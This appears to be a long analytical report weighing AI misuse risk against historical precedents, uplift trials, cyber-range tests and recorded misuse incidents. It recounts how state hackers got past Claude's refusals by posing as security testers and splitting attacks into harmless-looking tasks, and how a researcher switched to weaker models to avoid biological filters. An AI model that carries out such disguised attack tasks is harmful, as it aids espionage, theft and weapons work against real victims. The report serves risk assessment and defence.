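The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI can already provide some kinds of tacit knowledge, and that models can help users solve problems in real time over video and audio. The Belfer Center at Harvard similarly expects AI to replace some know-how that used to take decades to acquire. Ouagrham-Gormley replies that analysts who say this define tacit knowledge as tips that an expert could put into words. That is roughly Collins's weak type, and AI that provides it would help little with his other two types.

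In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) think the whole barrier is overstated. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who did the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive, and argue that language models can put into words what makes such projects succeed. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 about a demanding virology task and judged the guidance accurate. The explosives example doesn't show that written instructions are enough for biological weapons, because explosives are a matter of chemistry, where Danzig also thinks a recipe can be enough. The accurate virology guidance would not satisfy Ouagrham-Gormley, who doubts that a novice could carry it out.

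In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera takes a position between these. She compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by apprenticeship, and regards the skill barrier as real today. But even the most sceptical experts she interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots to lower it eventually. For now, specialists have to adjust automated laboratories for each new procedure, so a novice could not simply hand the work over to one.

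How much AI would have helped Aum Shinrikyo depends partly on how typical the cult was. Bleek attributes its failures as much to bungling as to the difficulty of biology. The cult lost interest quickly and began large-scale production without evidence that it had anything dangerous. A competent adviser, human or artificial, could have pointed this out. The cult would still have needed to obtain a dangerous strain, produce it and spread it without infecting its own members. Good advice on all of these steps might have changed the outcome, but help with only one probably would not have. Controlled trials with novices can test the effect of such advice more directly than a single case from the 1990s can.

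The cult was also unusual in wanting such weapons. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and medicine every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. The deadliest in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people.

This is reassuring about biologists, but less so about AI, which could give skills to people who never trained as biologists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a population of 100 million, one person in a million wants to carry out a biological attack and one in 10,000 has the skill. If the two are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.01. If AI raised the share with enough skill to one in 100, the expected number would rise to 1, even if no more people wanted to attack. A group that did not have to recruit scientists would also run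 less risk of one going to the police.

### The Soviet programme and a treaty without inspectors

In 1969 the United States announced the end of its biological weapons programme, and Britain then proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the British draft included on-site inspections, but the version American and Soviet negotiators agreed on did not. Governments signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, a few months after Soviet leaders had secretly approved a huge expansion of their own programme.

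Their reasons are still uncertain because the documents remain secret. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, points to the threats Soviet leaders perceived and to the ambitions of Soviet biologists. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and scientists appealed to the military in order to bring genetic engineering into the country.

A US deception campaign in the late 1960s may have encouraged the Soviet programme by falsely suggesting that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme of its own. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises Leitenberg and Zilinskas's research, says the campaign may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. Leitenberg cautions that the Soviet documents available from 1986 to 1992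 never mention the deception. If the campaign did have this effect, it would be another case, like the missile gap, in which a mistaken belief about a rival encouraged a build-up.

The Soviet biological weapons programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, some of them under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Other governments did not learn its full size until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. American and British officials pressed Soviet leaders about it as many as 15 times in 1990 and 1991, and Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it did, but Russian officials have since gone back to calling it purely defensive.

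The treaty therefore failed to stop the largest violator, although it required little of the countries that obeyed it. It may still have helped discourage governments from using such weapons. An article in the security magazine War on the Rocks notes that the Soviet Union never used its biological weapons in war, and attributes states' restraint to disgust, the danger to the attacker's own side and the norms that the convention upholds. These motives would have less effect on a cult that wanted to cause an apocalypse.

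Ouagrham-Gormley thinks inspections would help even if they never caught anyone, because a programme that has to stop work and move its equipment can lose months of delicate progress. However, an inspector who checks factories is unlikely to find a dose meant for one person. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for inspections, but in 2026 European governments reported that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with a rare toxin. Giordano's *Breaking (Bad) Biotech* notes that governments are treating this as a violation of the convention.

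Governments are still arguing over how to strengthen the biological weapons treaty. Their working group ended its December 2025 session without agreeing on a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). The UN disarmament office lists the group's tenth session for 7 to 11 December 2026.

A vaccine plant can hide weapons work. A treaty on AI would face a similar difficulty, because a data centre that trains a medical model looks much like one that trains a model for cyberattacks.

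The end of the Soviet programme is more encouraging, but less applicable to AI. Leitenberg reports that it apparently led to no proliferation. Only a handful of Russian biologists moved to countries that worried Western governments, and none of them had worked on the weapons. When a capability depends on experienced people, a government can slow its spread by offering them other jobs. American and European programmes did this by converting many of the facilities to civilian work, but job offers can't stop stolen model weights from spreading.

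### Encryption and bomb-making instructions

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s businesses wanted it to protect their data and ordinary people wanted it for privacy, but the US government feared that criminals would use it to hide from the police. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply to Thompson, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the government restricted exports of encryption software and proposed "backdoors" that would let officials read private messages. It also opened a criminal investigation under the Arms Export Control Act into a programmer who had released an encryption program.

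Export controls work best on physical goods that customs officers can stop. An encryption program is a set of instructions that anyone who receives it abroad can copy perfectly. Protesters illustrated this by wearing a T-shirt printed with the code for a well-known encryption method. Foreign programmers could also write their own versions, because the mathematics was public and they needed only an ordinary computer.

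Copying helped end the controls, but so did court rulings and decisions by the executive branch. Encryption went on to protect online shopping and banking. If the government had got its backdoors, anyone who found a way through one could have read the same messages as the police. Kapoor and Narayanan emphasise these benefits and do not try to count the crimes that encryption has helped to conceal, so their account is better evidence of the harm restriction would have caused than of the harm it might have prevented.

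The closest AI equivalent to published encryption is an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A leading model that a company keeps on its own servers is different, because a rival can't reproduce it from a published formula on an ordinary computer. Another difference is that encryption mainly protects its users. It can help a criminal hide a plan, but not design a pathogen or break into a hospital's network.

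Bomb-making instructions are more directly harmful. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalized distributing any bomb-making information online. That would have applied to chemistry teachers and publishers as well as terrorists. The version that eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

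That change made the law depend on intent instead of content, which suits a web page because the same information can be useful for mining or for murder. An intent test would be harder to apply to an AI company, which may not know what a user intends, though a company that hosts its own model can refuse suspicious requests. A model can also help a user more than a web page can, by correcting mistakes and adapting its advice.

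Kapoor and Narayanan also mention dynamite, a less comfortable precedent. Terrorists began using it soon after its invention, and their attacks helped drive an expansion of FBI surveillance. If governments leave a dangerous tool widely available, they may try to control its users instead. Toner expects the same problem with AI that can run on a laptop, so leaving the technology unrestricted can also reduce liberty.

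### Free tools for finding software flaws

Automated tools for finding software flaws are a precedent for AI-assisted hacking, and nobody restricted them. Fuzzers feed a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs until one makes it fail. Symbolic execution tools work out which inputs would lead a program down each possible path. Both can reveal flaws that an attacker could exploit, on a scale that no person could match.

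Tools that find software flaws have been free to download for years. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that defenders benefited most, because they had better access to the systems being tested and could fix the flaws they found. The cybersecurity industry paid for much of the work. Kapoor and Narayanan ask why AI that finds flaws should require extraordinary restrictions when society has already coped with superhuman tools for the same job.

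They concede that the early internet was unsafe. Self-spreading programs called worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites. They also accept that government action might have reduced the harm. So the good outcome came only after this damage, and it depended on people building better defences.

Hendrycks and colleagues explain why those defences may not protect everyone. Popular browsers get frequent fixes, but power and water systems may go years or decades without them because operators can't interrupt the service or the company that made the software has closed. Giving everyone a tool that finds flaws therefore helps a browser's makers more than it helps a water plant. Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about neglected systems, and say schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

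A fuzzer typically reports that a program has failed, and a skilled person then has to work out whether the failure can be used in an attack, whereas Mythos could find the flaw and write the exploit. The older tools therefore left the shortage of skilled attackers largely in place, but newer AI models may reduce it.

### How writers choose their cases

People who fear AI misuse usually compare it to pathogens, and people who think the danger is manageable compare it to encryption. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that a technology should spread freely if it favours defenders, but not if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They support their view of AI with the Black Death, the Tokyo sarin attack and the failure of American plans to shield the country from nuclear missiles. Kapoor and Narayanan use encryption and fuzzers as their examples. Each set of examples makes sense to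 readers who already agree about whether AI favours attackers or defenders, so neither set can settle that question.

A single case can look different depending on which part a writer picks. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack without discussing its years of biological failure. Ouagrham-Gormley and Olvera focus on failed biological programmes, which seem to show that expertise is hard to replace. Neither of the two biological agents the cult seriously tried to produce spreads from person to person. If the cult had succeeded, many people might have died, but it would not have started a pandemic, the outcome Hendrycks and colleagues fear most.

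The historical record is biased toward failed restrictions, because a restriction that prevented an attack leaves no visible evidence. The failed controls on encryption, for example, left court cases and T-shirts printed with the restricted code. The drawbacks of restriction can be just as hard to see as prevented attacks, since nobody can list the products that companies would have built without it.

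Choosing cases by their features before looking at how they turned out can reduce the bias. The table compares the cases on three features that affect how AI misuse might spread and cause harm.

| Case | Easy to copy? | Does an attacker need a physical step? | Can the harm spread by itself? | Closest use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Instructions are, but skill and materials are not | Yes | Yes, if the disease is contagious | Advice on pathogens |
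| Chemical weapons | Instructions are, but materials are not | Yes | No | Advice on toxic chemicals |
| Encryption | Yes | No | No | Open-weight models, as software that nobody can recall |
| Bomb-making instructions | Yes | Yes | No | Answers to dangerous questions |
| Bug-finding tools | Yes | No | Yes, through worms | Finding and exploiting software flaws |

No row fits AI as a whole, because a single model can both advise on chemistry and search for software flaws. Encryption is a good guide to how hard it would be to recall published weights, but not to what people could do with them. Biological weapons are the better guide to the worst possible harm, though they involve physical barriers that a hacker would not face. Someone could reasonably favour strict controls on dangerous biological materials and free access to most bug-finding tools, even if the same AI model were useful in both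 areas.

The precedents also can't show what happens when skill becomes easy to copy. Aum Shinrikyo had to recruit experts, the Soviet plant had to wait for them to arrive, and the encryption programs and fuzzers of the time could not guide a beginner through an unfamiliar task. To learn how far AI can replace an expert, researchers have to give it to people who lack the expertise and measure what they can then do.

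## Controlled tests of whether AI helps people cause mass harm

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks trying to learn, without a teacher, how to produce a harmless virus. About half could ask AI for help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes this experiment, the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with complex biology in a real laboratory. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Experiments like this provide evidence about one term in the formula for expected harm, the chance that an attempt succeeds.

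### A laboratory trial with novices

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use AI and the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Most participants were undergraduates, and half were from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

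Participants received objectives but no instructions, so they had to find the methods themselves and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Together they represent the process a trained biologist can use to make a virus from its genetic sequence.

Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues chose completion of all three core tasks as their main measure. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three.

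The other results slightly favour AI. The AI group did better at four of the five tasks in the trial, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 80% and 63%. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues then broke the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

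Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also built a statistical model that pooled evidence from all the tasks. They built the model after the trial, so its results are weaker evidence than those from the measure they had chosen in advance.

| Measure | Success rate with AI divided by success rate without | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
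| All three core tasks, pooled model | 1.32 | 0.69–2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that AI made no difference. All three ranges include 1, but they also include 2, which would mean a doubling. At the top of the first range, AI would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%.

The trial turned out to be too small to narrow this down. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed had expected 12% and 27%. Participants in both groups did much worse. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising completion from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The result is therefore weak evidence against a moderate effect, but much stronger evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not turn most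 novices into competent virologists in eight weeks.

### What held the novices back

Both sides of the argument over tacit knowledge can cite the trial. Ouagrham-Gormley, who doubts that AI can supply the hands-on skill biology needs, could point out that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A video can show a technique that is hard to describe. People who used AI more heavily were also no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

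Experts expected growing cells to depend on tacit knowledge the most of any task, because it involves keeping samples sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. But more than half of the internet group learned to do it.

Participants had trouble assembling DNA partly because the AI models often gave them the wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group first requested materials sooner, but was no more likely to request the right ones. Better models could make fewer of these errors, and Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology already do. The trial's result may therefore go out of date faster than if manual skill had been the only obstacle.

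In some ways the trial was easier than a real attempt to make a weapon. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks. Nobody had to obtain a dangerous pathogen, spread it or hide from the police. But it was harder in that participants could not ask another person for help or study at home, and they had only 156 hours, while a determined group could take years.

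The participants' inexperience may matter more than any of this. A trained biologist can more easily notice when a model is wrong and ask a useful follow-up question, so the same models might help a biologist more than they helped these novices. Hong and colleagues say that their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies founded, was one of the trial's two funders. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design.

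### Why written tests give higher scores

AI models do far better on tests done entirely on a computer. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives scores of 40–57% for several models on the Virology Capabilities Test and 79–100% on longer written virology tasks. The Virology Capabilities Test is difficult, so a score of 57% is better than it may sound. Hong and colleagues note that leading models outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting.

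Researchers have also run trials in which people write a plan, or look up the information for one, with or without AI. RAND and OpenAI published early trials in 2024, using models now long out of date. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, a report on how the company tested the model, describes trials about acquiring a biological weapon. After these and other tests, Anthropic could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help, so it released the model with stronger safeguards.

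Claude Opus 4 was also among the models Hong's participants used, so the age of the models can't fully explain why written tests cause more alarm than the laboratory trial did.

Part of the explanation is that a knowledge test scores the model alone, so it does not measure uplift. If a novice could find the same answers with a search engine, even a model with a perfect score would give them no advantage.

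Experts also write the test questions. They use the right technical terms and include the relevant facts, while a novice may leave out an important detail. Many of Hong's participants may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

Finally, a plan can get a high grade and still fail in the laboratory, where one bad step can ruin the experiment unless somebody works out what went wrong and tries again. Suppose a plan has ten steps and a model gets each one right nine times out of ten. A grader who marked the steps separately would award about 90%, but all ten would be right only about 35% of the time.

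Written tests are probably better for judging how a model could help an expert, while the laboratory trial is probably better for judging what a novice could do with it. We can't learn much from either about people in between, such as someone with a biology degree and a little experience.

### Where developers draw the line

Developers have to decide how strongly to protect a new model before anyone can run an eight-week trial with it. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, a model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of rare experts, whose scarcity Anthropic considers the main limit on developing novel weapons.

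In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reached the same decision on both thresholds, citing weaknesses that limit how well the model can replace scarce experts. In November the company judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be below CB-2 too.

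Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes an account of an exercise that informed the November decision. Participants, including teams of experts, had 16 hours to work on a problem involving either viruses that infect bacteria or rare-earth elements. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. However, no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how original its ideas were. Mythos 5.2 evidently sped up desk research a great deal, but it did not produce plans that the graders thought practical.

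Participants and graders estimated those time savings, and such estimates may be unreliable. In Hong's trial, people without AI became more convinced over the weeks that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did.

Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews system cards, agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably did not reach CB-2. But he wants Anthropic to state which results would have changed its conclusion, and he doubts that its methods would predict a sudden jump in ability.

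The threshold has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording was about helping moderately resourced teams that had expert backing, while the new wording requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in whether its models meet the threshold, calls this a clarification, but the new test looks harder to meet. A model that greatly helped a competent team without replacing its best scientist might have met the old threshold but not the new one.

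CB-2 matters less in practice than the argument might suggest, because Anthropic puts extra biological safeguards on models it judges to be below that threshold. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, which has strong safeguards, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos.

CB-1 is the more relevant threshold for a group like Aum Shinrikyo, whose sarin was a known weapon. *Section 2* reports that two experts in defence against chemical weapons found Mythos Preview useful but saw no novel insights from it. This is only mildly reassuring, because a group would not need novel insights to repeat the Tokyo attack. If Danzig is right that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, written advice might also help more with chemistry than it did with biology in Hong's trial.

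Treating Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 is partly a precaution, so it does not prove that a novice could use the model to make a weapon. Hong's trial does not show that the precaution is unnecessary, because it used models more than a year older than Opus 5.5. Repeating the trial with current models would be more informative than debating the existing evidence.

### Simulated networks

Tests of hacking are easier to interpret because a model can carry out the whole attack itself. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks for models to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that this would take people 20 hours.

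In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It failed on Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed both.

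The institute then built Zero Energy, a harder network belonging to an imaginary company that does sensitive research. Unlike The Last Ones, it had no planted way in for models to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised on its design, and it took five months to build. OpenAI's models broke into it the first time the institute used it. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the result as evidence of a rapid advance since April.

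| Network | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

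These samples are small, and twelve successes in a row are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%. Even that rate would be far above what any model had achieved on the easier network in April.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a successful attack cost a median of $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Both models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, a kind of original security research the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

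The conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching for intruders or responding to them. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, although they had no passwords. The result is therefore better evidence of how well the models can move through a network than of whether they could have got in from outside.

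The test had no security team, which is probably its biggest difference from a well-run company. An attacker who sets off an alarm may lose everything gained so far, and the test could not show whether the models would have avoided detection. But many organisations have no security team either. The test also had no safeguards, which makes it a poorer guide to what ordinary users of GPT-6.2 Astra could do, but not to what someone could do with stolen model weights or an equally capable open-weight model.

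Other conditions made the test harder than a real attack. The models had no internet access, and the network had no real users for them to trick. The institute regards the results as a minimum for what the models can do.

The trend also matters because companies are not necessarily aiming for it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's view that hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. By contrast, a state enriches uranium to weapons grade on purpose. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Its November 2025 estimate was eight months. At the newer rate, task length would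 grow almost sixfold in a year instead of almost threefold.

### Tests on real software

A simulated company can be easier to attack than a real one in ways its designers overlooked, so tests on real products are a useful check. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports how well the model found unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% to 17% at each level. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite", so GPT-6 Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy does not mean that it can break into every system. GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that human ideas of difficulty are only a rough guide to what is difficult for AI.

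OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level. A model can meet OpenAI's definition by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. The AI Security Institute, a government body, considers that the results of its Zero Energy experiment support this rating. Anthropic's biological ratings, by contrast, depend much more on the company's own judgement.

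Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview found a seven-month lead (90% range of 3 to 13 months) by combining about fifteen tests. Most of these tests measure how well a model can write an exploit, which shows why it helps to separate finding a flaw from exploiting it.

Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations that used it, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so the increase may partly reflect more effort spent looking for flaws. A fair comparison would have required giving an older model the same budget.

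The closest thing to one was a test on curl, a heavily audited piece of software that its maintainers had reportedly already checked with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the main improvement may have been in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious. Those improvements could still save defenders a lot of work.

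### From a successful test to a mass-casualty attack

The evidence that AI can carry out a harmful task is much stronger for hacking than for biology. One reason is that researchers can test hacking on a simulated network that runs real software, so the model does much of what it would do in a real attack. A realistic test of a biological attack would be dangerous, so researchers use a harmless virus and stop well short of making a weapon.

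Cyber tests are also cheaper to repeat. At the median cost, twelve attacks on Zero Energy come to about $2,000, so the institute can test each new model as it appears. Hong and colleagues needed 153 people for eight weeks, and by the time they published their results, developers had replaced the models in the study.

However, the cyber ranges did not compare people with AI to people without it. This gap hardly matters for novices, since someone who could never have broken into Zero Energy would only have to give the model a goal and pay the bill. Skilled hackers might gain mainly in speed and cost, and measuring that would require testing teams with the model against teams without it.

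Neither kind of test comes close to measuring an attack on the scale of a nuclear weapon. A successful attack on Zero Energy ended with control of one imaginary company's network. To kill tens of thousands of people, an attacker would have to do something like disable power or hospital systems in many places at once and keep them down while engineers tried to restore them. Cooling Tower comes closest to this, but it simulates only an industrial control system, not the people who would depend on it.

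A contagious pathogen could plausibly kill that many people or more, but the controlled evidence about AI's help is weakest for this kind of attack. Hong's participants never had to obtain or release anything dangerous. Estimates of the deaths from an AI-assisted biological attack must therefore rely on other evidence, such as past epidemics, and on assumptions about how much AI would help with the untested steps.

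Experiments also can't measure how many people will try to cause mass harm. Hong's participants took part for the pay, and the models attacked Zero Energy because the institute told them to. Real attackers may make little use of the most advanced abilities these tests measure. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but that none exploited a new kind of weakness.

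## Recorded misuse of deployed AI systems

Recorded incidents are evidence of what people choose to do with AI. Most of the detailed records come from AI companies, which can examine how customers use their models. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for breaking its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It describes only a few operations in detail, chosen because they are unusual, so these cases are a better guide to what determined attackers can do with AI than to ordinary misuse.

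### Espionage

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

The hackers built a system that split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and decided what to steal.

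Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the hackers claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and to be testing defences. Each task looked legitimate on its own, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a model often lacks the information to recognise a crime. But Anthropic eventually detected the campaign from its sustained activity, which formed a pattern that no single request revealed.

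The 80–90% figure is Claude's share of the labour, not a measure of uplift. A state-sponsored group could probably have broken into some of these organisations without AI. The hackers relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, and Claude mainly ran them at a speed and scale that would normally take a team. Its output also included passwords that did not work and public information presented as a discovery, so people had to check its results.

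Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a later Russian campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The hackers' AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) checked whether security products could detect the group's malicious software, and rewrote the software until the products could not detect it. Defenders used to slow such groups down by learning to recognise their tools. Automated rewriting weakens this defence, which works against many kinds of attacker. The group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

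### Theft and fraud

Criminals have also used AI to steal data. Anthropic's 2026 report describes data thieves with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They took more than a terabyte from one technology company, including millions of payment card records. In another case, a thief obtained login tokens for more than 40 corporate systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

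Stolen records are easier to count than financial losses. A Russian-speaking criminal who stole about 26 gigabytes from one victim sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million, through extortion or by selling the data. This asking price doesn't show that anyone paid. Even a confirmed payment would probably overstate AI's share of the harm, because criminals stole and sold data this way before they had AI.

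AI's contribution is easier to estimate in a fraud by a Chinese app studio, which ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people, and the apps charged users to keep chatting. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages. If a person could write 1,000 messages a day, about 170 people would have had to work every day to write as many. Claude saved the studio a lot of labour, but organised crime could have hired that many people. The studio still hired real people to make video calls, which Claude could not do.

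### Propaganda

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* announced that the company had banned accounts linked to Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. The Russian operators ran a front organisation called the Social Research Center, which recruited researchers in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russia, and that much of what the centre published seems to have been their own work. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

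The Iranian campaign used seven fake Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) adds that the Russian accounts seem to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. In some internal reports, the operators boasted of successes, including a response from a member of the European Parliament. They had reason to exaggerate to their superiors, but OpenAI also investigated the campaigns' reach itself and found that false stories in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. AI can write any number of social media comments, but the operators still had to find an audience. The campaigns' reach also doesn't show whether the stories changed people's minds.

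### Biology and weapons

Anthropic's 2026 report also describes five cases of scientists using Claude for biological research that could have harmful uses. None was an attack, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* makes the stronger claim that researchers used the models to develop biological weapons.

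One case involved avian influenza, which has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections but does not spread efficiently between people. A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters block this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones. Anthropic judges that the weaker models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

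Intent is hard to establish in such cases because the same experiments could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain or help someone create one. Anthropic points out that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet programme Biopreparat thought their work was basic or defensive. A state could therefore use AI in a weapons programme without any of the users showing malicious intent.

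A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a guided rocket and within hours asked Claude to help work out why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic banned the group's accounts, but the group had already built simulation software that works without Claude.

### The worst recorded harm beside a nuclear explosion

None of these cases is known to have killed anyone. The most serious harms are mass data theft, fraud and state surveillance, including a system in Mali that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. Surveillance on that scale can help a government persecute its opponents, but even a nuclear bomb that misfired in a city could kill tens of thousands of people. If we leave aside military use of AI in war, the cases are much more consistent with misuse being serious but bounded than with it being comparable to nuclear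 weapons.

However, the record is short, and the people most likely to attempt mass murder are rare. If a group with Aum Shinrikyo's ambitions appears about once every thirty years, there is about a 90% chance that none will appear in a given three-year period. Three years without an AI-assisted massacre would therefore be likely even if AI guaranteed that every such group succeeded.

The record also includes few cases involving the most capable models. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable models. This may be partly because of the company's safeguards, which a stolen or open-weight model could lack.

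### What the records miss

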